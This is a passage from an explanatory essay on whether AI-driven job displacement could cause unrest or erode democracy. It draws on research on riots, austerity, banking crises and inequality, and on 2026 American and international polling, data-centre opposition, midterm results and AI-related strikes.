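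On this evidence, displacement is most likely to cause riots when it is fast, concentrated in a few places and leaves people without alternatives. AI displacement on Amodei's timetable would be fast, and AI might also take over the jobs that displaced people would move into. But office workers are mostly in large cities with many employers, and they have savings and unemployment insurance. England had poor relief in 1830, but the system was under strain. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let a society adopt the technology without ruining the people it displaces.

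The riots may also have hindered technological change. According to the abstract of the working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, the adoption of new technology and patenting both slowed for decades in the areas that rioted, although the published article does not repeat this.

### Budget cuts and banking crises

If displacement shrinks revenue from taxes on pay, governments may have to cut spending. *Austerity and anarchy*, by Ponticelli and Voth, studies the effect of such cuts on unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. It counts the riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported each year. In years when spending rose, the average country had fewer than 1.4 incidents. The average was 2.7 in years with cuts of more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 in years with cuts of 5% or more. Tax rises had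 almost no effect on the number of incidents.

Governments often cut spending in recessions, when people may be angry anyway, but the link between cuts and unrest held when Ponticelli and Voth adjusted for economic growth and, for the years after 1970, for unemployment. They also predicted each country's cuts from those that nearby countries had made the year before, on the theory that governments copy their neighbours. By this method, a cut of 2.5% of GDP adds about 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, about ten times the simple estimate of 0.16. They suggest that the simple estimate is too low because governments avoid cuts when unrest is likely, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Political moods that cross borders could also inflate the larger figure, even though the method leaves out neighbours that had unrest.

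The extra incidents were mostly strikes, demonstrations and riots, and the link appeared only in full democracies, where protest is legal and newspapers report it. This is evidence about unrest within democracies, and only weak evidence about what ends them. It suggests that a government short of money would face less unrest by raising taxes than by cutting benefits. But few of these governments had to replace a large part of their tax base within a few years.

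Financial crises disrupt politics more than other downturns do. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, compared the years before and after banking crises, drawing on 827 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. The far right won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Adjusted for growth and inflation, its vote share rose by about 30% of its earlier level. The far left did not gain. The combined number of strikes, riots and demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year to nearly 3. Since the Second World War, crises have brought more demonstrations and strikes but no increase in violent riots. Most of these effects disappeared within ten years.

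Funke and colleagues found little or no change of this kind after ordinary recessions, even after those deeper than the average financial crisis. One possible reason is that voters see a banking crisis as somebody's fault.

Mass layoffs might therefore do much more political damage if they also brought down banks, as they threaten to do in CitriniResearch's scenario of failing mortgages. But even without a banking crisis, AI layoffs might do more damage than an ordinary recession. Most people who lose their jobs in a recession can expect the jobs to come back, and people whom AI displaces may not. Anelli and colleagues found that robots raised the radical-right vote in western Europe without any financial crisis. Voters might also blame the companies that profit from AI layoffs, since those companies are well known.

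### Educated people without the jobs they trained for

Displaced office workers would be far better educated than the Swing rioters, and some theorists think that educated people who lose out are especially dangerous. The best known is Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history. In 2010 he predicted in the journal Nature that political instability would grow in the United States over the following decade. His main reason was "elite overproduction", in which more people expect positions of wealth and power than a society can provide. Some of those who miss out then turn against the system and mobilise ordinary people whose wages are falling.

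Turchin's index of political stress, as Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, sets it out, multiplies three kinds of pressure:

stress = (u × y / w) × (N / I) × (D × (1 − T))

Here w is the median wage relative to GDP per person, u is the share of people who live in cities, and y is the share in their twenties. N is the number of elites and I is their income. D is public debt relative to GDP, and T is the share of people who trust the government. If AI cut elite incomes by a fifth and nothing else changed, the index would rise by a quarter.

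Turchin's index climbs steeply after 2010, and American unrest grew in that decade. But Georgescu points out that Turchin and his co-author Andrey Korotayev calculated elite numbers and incomes from the relative wage instead of measuring them. In their model, elite income peaks around 1987 and then falls, but the actual income share of the top fifth of households kept rising. When Georgescu put measured figures into the formula, the index stayed flat. The number of law students per person, another measure of would-be elites, held steady until 2009 and then fell. The index's other variables explain only about 18% of the variation in demonstrations.

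Georgescu's measure of income also has a weakness. The theory is about people who trained for elite jobs and did not get them, and the income of those who did can rise while the number of disappointed candidates grows. Pay for new law graduates is a more suitable measure. It dropped to 75% of its pre-crisis level by 2011 but reached 154% by 2019, so it rose for most of the decade in which unrest grew.

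This is good evidence against elite overproduction as an explanation of recent American politics. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because Georgescu found no long fall in educated people's earnings, and AI could cause one.

The sociologist James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions happen when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal, because people's expectations keep growing after their incomes stop rising. A well-paid analyst who loses a career to AI would fit this pattern. But Davies built the theory from places that had rebelled, including Russia in 1917 and Egypt in 1952, so his cases can't show how often such reversals pass without a revolution. The United States had no revolution when the Great Depression ended a decade of prosperity.

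Claims about unemployed graduates have the same problem. In Tunisia, where the Arab Spring began, more than a fifth of graduates in the labour force had no job in 2010. Early reports described Mohamed Bouazizi, the street vendor whose self-immolation set off the protests, as a graduate, but he had not finished secondary school. Many young graduates in Greece and Spain were also unemployed after 2008. Both countries had mass protests and many voters left the established parties, but both remained democracies. In Weimar Germany, a more alarming case, Nazi students won control of the national student union in 1931, when graduates had dismal prospects, two years before Hitler came to power. Britain and the United States also had unemployed graduates in the 1930s, but their democracies survived.

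The economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor combined surveys of individuals with data on many countries instead of picking cases. They found that protest is more likely where education has risen and the economy has not kept up. They also linked the resulting instability to pressure for democracy, so graduates without prospects may be a greater threat to dictators than to elected governments.

### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

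For a long time, the best reason not to worry about rich democracies was that they did not collapse. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied regimes between 1950 and 1990 and reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, about $6,000 in 1985 prices. The countries where AI threatens the most office jobs are far richer than that.

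In that period the main threat to democracy was a military coup. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied slower damage, in which an elected leader harasses the press, weakens the courts and undermines confidence in elections. They counted a democracy as eroding if experts' ratings showed a clear decline within five years both in how well voters, journalists and civic groups could hold the government to account and in how well courts and parliament could. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average.

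In their simplest model, the chance that a country is eroding in a given year depends only on its Gini coefficient after taxes and benefits, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

log odds of erosion = −4.93 + 0.067 × Gini

Sweden's Gini of 26.4 corresponds to a 4% chance of democratic erosion, and the American Gini of 38.4 to an 8.4% chance. If inequality causes erosion at this rate and AI raised the American Gini by five points, the American chance would rise to about 11%.

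The link between income inequality and democratic erosion held in more than 100 versions of the analysis, including comparisons of the same country at different times. Wealth inequality also predicted erosion, and the share of wealth owned by the richest 1% was a slightly better predictor than any other measure. That matters if AI narrows pay gaps but concentrates wealth. Higher national income protected democracies less, and less reliably, than lower inequality did, and older democracies were no safer than young ones.

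Przeworski and Limongi's finding can still be true, because wealth may protect a democracy from collapse without protecting it from a leader who bends the rules. Only one of the 22 countries, Venezuela, had become an autocracy by 2020 under the classification Rau and Stokes use, though their sample leaves out democracies that fell to coups.

The blog post *Economics and/or politics* (2025) objects that Rau and Stokes did not consider whether a country has a presidential or a parliamentary system. Many very unequal democracies are in Latin America and have presidential systems, so the system of government could explain part of the link. The comparisons within countries address much of this objection, because countries rarely change their system.

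It is also unclear how inequality would erode democracy. Partisan hostility is one likely route, since it makes voters more willing to excuse their own side's abuses, but Rau and Stokes found that inequality still predicted erosion after they adjusted for this hostility. In *Reply to Fiscella* (2025), they agreed that the mechanisms need more research. Democracy can also erode while inequality falls, as it did in Bolivia and Ecuador when left-wing leaders weakened democratic checks.

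Other researchers are less confident that inequality harms democracy. *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective* (Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon, 2025) describes earlier results as mixed, and the essay *Does inequality undermine democracy* calls the evidence thin. *Enough is enough* (Douwenga, van Ham and colleagues, 2026) found that support for democracy within a country is lower when inequality is higher. A similar pattern appears between countries, but the study could not rule out that differences in national income explain it. Schechtl (2025) compared the 50 American states, which share one federal constitution, and found that states where wealth became more concentrated also tended to become less democratic.

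Studies of violence disagree too. Georgescu cites a study of 71 countries by Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti, who found that inequality leads to political instability. James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that income inequality did not predict civil war. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues later found that inequality between ethnic groups did. Displaced office workers are not an ethnic group and have no territory to fight over, so civil war is one of the least likely results of AI displacement.

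### If governments no longer need workers

All these studies are about people who can make trouble for a government, but some writers on AI worry that displaced workers will lose that ability. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers, and workers can strike. If AI fills those roles, governments have less reason to listen, and this can happen without anyone seizing power. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the result to states that live off oil, whose rulers have little reason to educate people or tolerate opposition. A government that lives off a few AI companies might behave the same way. Amodei makes a similar argument when he says that democracy rests on the economic leverage of ordinary people.

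Ponticelli and Voth suggest that fear of unrest is one reason governments avoid or delay spending cuts. In 1995, French railway and other public workers went on strike against a plan to reduce the budget deficit, and after several weeks the government dropped its planned changes to their pensions. If AI systems did the work of tax and benefits offices, a government could outlast a strike by clerks.

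But general strikes make up only about 13% of the incidents that Ponticelli and Voth counted, and people without jobs can still demonstrate. The Swing rioters had little economic leverage, because farmers no longer needed them for threshing. Most of them could not vote, and the army defeated them. Even so, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argue that the riots helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the government in 1830 still depended on its soldiers' loyalty, whereas one with automated police and weapons would have much less to fear from a crowd.

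People without jobs can also have a lot of political power. Politicians in rich countries, for example, are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. The argument about lost leverage is therefore weak if AI displaces a tenth or a fifth of workers, and stronger if it does nearly all work. Even then, voters would still have power as long as governments obeyed election results.

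The comparison with oil is also uncertain. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil made them less democratic, while Michael Ross argues that it has done so since about 1980. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it now saves much of the money in a public fund. Rich democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before AI companies became their main source of revenue. But Norway still needed its workers, and taxes and other revenue unrelated to oil pay for roughly three-quarters of its government's spending.

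## What people say and how they vote about AI

Studies of votes and unrest so far are about robots, imports, threshing machines and banking crises. Pollsters have asked people about AI itself, and in November 2026 Americans voted in the first national elections where it was a prominent issue. Opposition to AI is already strong, although few people have lost work to it.

### American opinion

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways, because poll answers depend on the wording. All five questioned randomly chosen people rather than volunteers. The table includes some figures from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

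| Survey, all in 2026 | People | Question in short | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Does AI do more harm or more good? | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
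| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | How will AI affect the country over the next decade? | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

The share of people with positive views varies a lot between surveys, partly because some offer a middle answer, which 37% of people chose in Pew's. But negative views outnumber positive ones in every survey, and the gap in Pew's has grown. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in November 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording, and now outnumber them by more than five to one.

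Between 24 and 28 September, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. According to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

Jobs are a large part of people's worry about AI. In the Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected it to add jobs. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29, the age group with the clearest job losses in the payroll records, thought AI did more harm than good. But 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so a negative view of AI is weak evidence of how someone feels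 about displacement.

Better-paid workers are more hopeful about AI, even though it can do more of their work. Four in ten of those earning $100,000 or more expect AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000, according to Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*. If AI displaced the higher earners, it would disappoint people who now expect to gain from it.

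### Europe and Asia

People in most other countries seem to like AI more than Americans do. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). When Ipsos asked Americans about AI's present effect on society, 35% called it negative and 10% positive, while most thought it mixed (*Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*).

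In a 32-country Ipsos survey in 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Gallup's researchers call a similar pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. One possible reason is that rich countries have more of the office jobs that AI can do.

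Denmark does not fit this pattern. It is rich and its businesses use AI more than those in any other EU country, yet in a four-country survey by the political economist Julian Jacobs, Danes who expected AI to help the economy outnumbered those who expected harm by 24 percentage points. In Britain, negative views of AI's effect on jobs outnumbered positive ones by 36 points. The two questions differ, but Danish workers were also the least afraid of losing their own jobs to AI. This may be partly because Denmark makes hiring and firing easy and gives generous support to people who lose their jobs.

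### What workers would lose besides pay

The same survey is the most direct evidence on whether AI could cause political discontent through lost meaning and status as well as lost income. Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind supported the research.

Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers by what they rated as most important to them. A third valued purpose most, 26% valued pay and benefits, 23% valued the community at work and 17% valued status. These shares probably understate the importance of pay. About a third of the workers gave their highest rating to more than one motive, and Jacobs generally assigned them to the rarer one, so someone who gave top marks to both pay and purpose counts as valuing purpose.

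Jacobs then asked workers whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%, if they kept their benefits. Just over half would leave for 80% of their salary, and about three-quarters for 100%. A fifth would not leave even for 120%. That share was 29% in India, where most of the online sample were urban graduates, and between 16% and 18% in the other countries.

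A full replacement income would be enough for most workers, at least in a hypothetical choice, but many planned to keep working. People who valued status accepted the lowest offers, and 55% of them said they would look for other paid work or start a business. If AI could do that work too, the same payment would be worth less to them.

### Expected job losses and a "rigged" system

In the UK, Jacobs also asked people whether the economic and political system was rigged to serve the rich and powerful. The table shows how much more strongly workers agreed when their expectations about AI were one standard deviation worse. Both columns are in standard deviations.

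| What workers value most | Expected harm to jobs in their industry | Expected loss of their own job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay and benefits | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| The work itself | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Community | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Status | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The figures for industry harm are all distinguishable from zero, whereas none of the figures for losing one's own job are. A likely reason is that many people who expect AI to replace their job are optimistic about it. About half of those who valued something other than pay also expected AI to improve the supply of jobs in their industry.

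Neither expectation was associated with more support for right-wing or populist parties in the four countries. Among people who valued the work itself, those who expected more harm to their industry were less likely to vote for such parties. In the UK, white-collar workers who thought AI would replace them favoured redistribution more, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Manual and service workers who thought the same did not. This is weak evidence that displaced professionals might turn left, unlike the factory workers in the robot studies.

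Jacobs acknowledges finding only associations. People who already distrust politics may expect the worst from AI, and gloomy people may give gloomy answers to both questions. Even with age, education and income included, the statistical model explains only about 8% of the variation in whether people think the system is rigged.

### Telling people about job losses

Experiments can test whether information about job losses changes people's views by giving it to some people and comparing their views with other people's. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, but made no meaningful difference to support for retraining or a universal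 basic income.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany for *The End of Work Feels Near*. Most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Reading reassuring scientific findings about the likely effects reduced these concerns, though the response depended on what people already believed.

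Golin and Rauh told workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. The information changed their views on redistribution and made them more likely to say they would join a union, but it didn't make them more willing to retrain or change occupation. The effects came mostly from workers who learned their risk was higher than they had thought.

The experiments had mixed results on what people want from government. Forecasts of when AI will arrive hardly changed people's answers in Menon and Zhang's experiment, but figures for the risk of losing a job did in Golin and Rauh's. None of the experiments can show how people would react to losing a career, a much larger shock than reading a paragraph in a survey. A Japanese experiment running until March 2027, *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (2026), will test whether beliefs about AI's effect on jobs change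 support for redistribution.

### Data centres

Some of the growth in opposition probably comes from things people can already see, not from forecasts about jobs. Data centres are the most visible. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area. It also cites Politico polling in which the share who believed that data centres raise electricity bills grew from 43% in January to nearly 60% in July.

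Local opponents blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. In July, New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November, and 40 went against the industry. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

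### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, treated AI as a newly prominent issue and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

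In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) disagreed that this was "the AI election" and thought AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

Hashim's reading is more convincing. A voter can call AI a major factor and still vote for their usual party. In the AP-NORC poll five weeks before the election, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, so AI gave the Democrats almost no advantage to turn into a landslide. The places most exposed to AI were also unlikely to switch parties. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 were mainly urban areas that already leaned left in 2024, according to research Lichtenberg cites.

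The campaign was also a first test of Amodei's warning that AI fortunes will buy political influence. By Gage's count, groups that want stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million on the elections, and groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Two of the groups that want stricter rules targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, though some might have lost anyway. The industry's side has more to spend. Its main network received $75 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the family of OpenAI's president, well over twice what that side spent.

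### Strikes, protests and violence

The best-known strikes over AI were in Hollywood. Screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, partly to limit how studios could use AI, and both won contract terms on AI. In 2024, video game performers went on strike over digital copies of their voices and movements, and they reached a deal in 2025. These strikes worked because studios still needed the strikers, and Amodei fears that workers will lose this leverage.

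Some opposition has been violent. A crowd in San Francisco burned an empty Waymo robotaxi in February 2024, and people set fire to several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests about immigration raids. Neither attack was clearly about jobs. Other protests have been tiny, such as the one shown in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), where a small group held signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

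These events are far milder than the Swing riots, which involved thousands of incidents. Counts of blocked data centres are a poor guide to unrest because they measure how often opponents succeeded, not how many people protested.

### Why opposition came before displacement

People can oppose AI long before it takes their job. In Kurer's study, routine workers moved towards right-wing populists while they still had work, and nearly eight in ten Americans already expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Electricity bills also rise before any large gain in living standards, including for people whose jobs AI can't do.

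So far, most of this opposition has gone through elections, ballot measures and local planning decisions, which is a reason to think democracy is coping. Farm labourers in 1830 broke threshing machines because they could not vote against them, whereas a town today can stop a data centre by voting against it. The demand for regulation is also bipartisan. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 65% of people said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

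But these votes have mostly dealt with land and electricity. A county's ban on data centres doesn't protect its office workers, because their employers can use AI that runs somewhere else. Protecting jobs or incomes would take national laws. Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party cannot wait for the 2028 election to deliver those rules. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but it would need President Trump's signature. Many people already trust neither party to handle AI, and if office jobs disappeared while Congress and the president blocked each other, more people might conclude that voting doesn't help.
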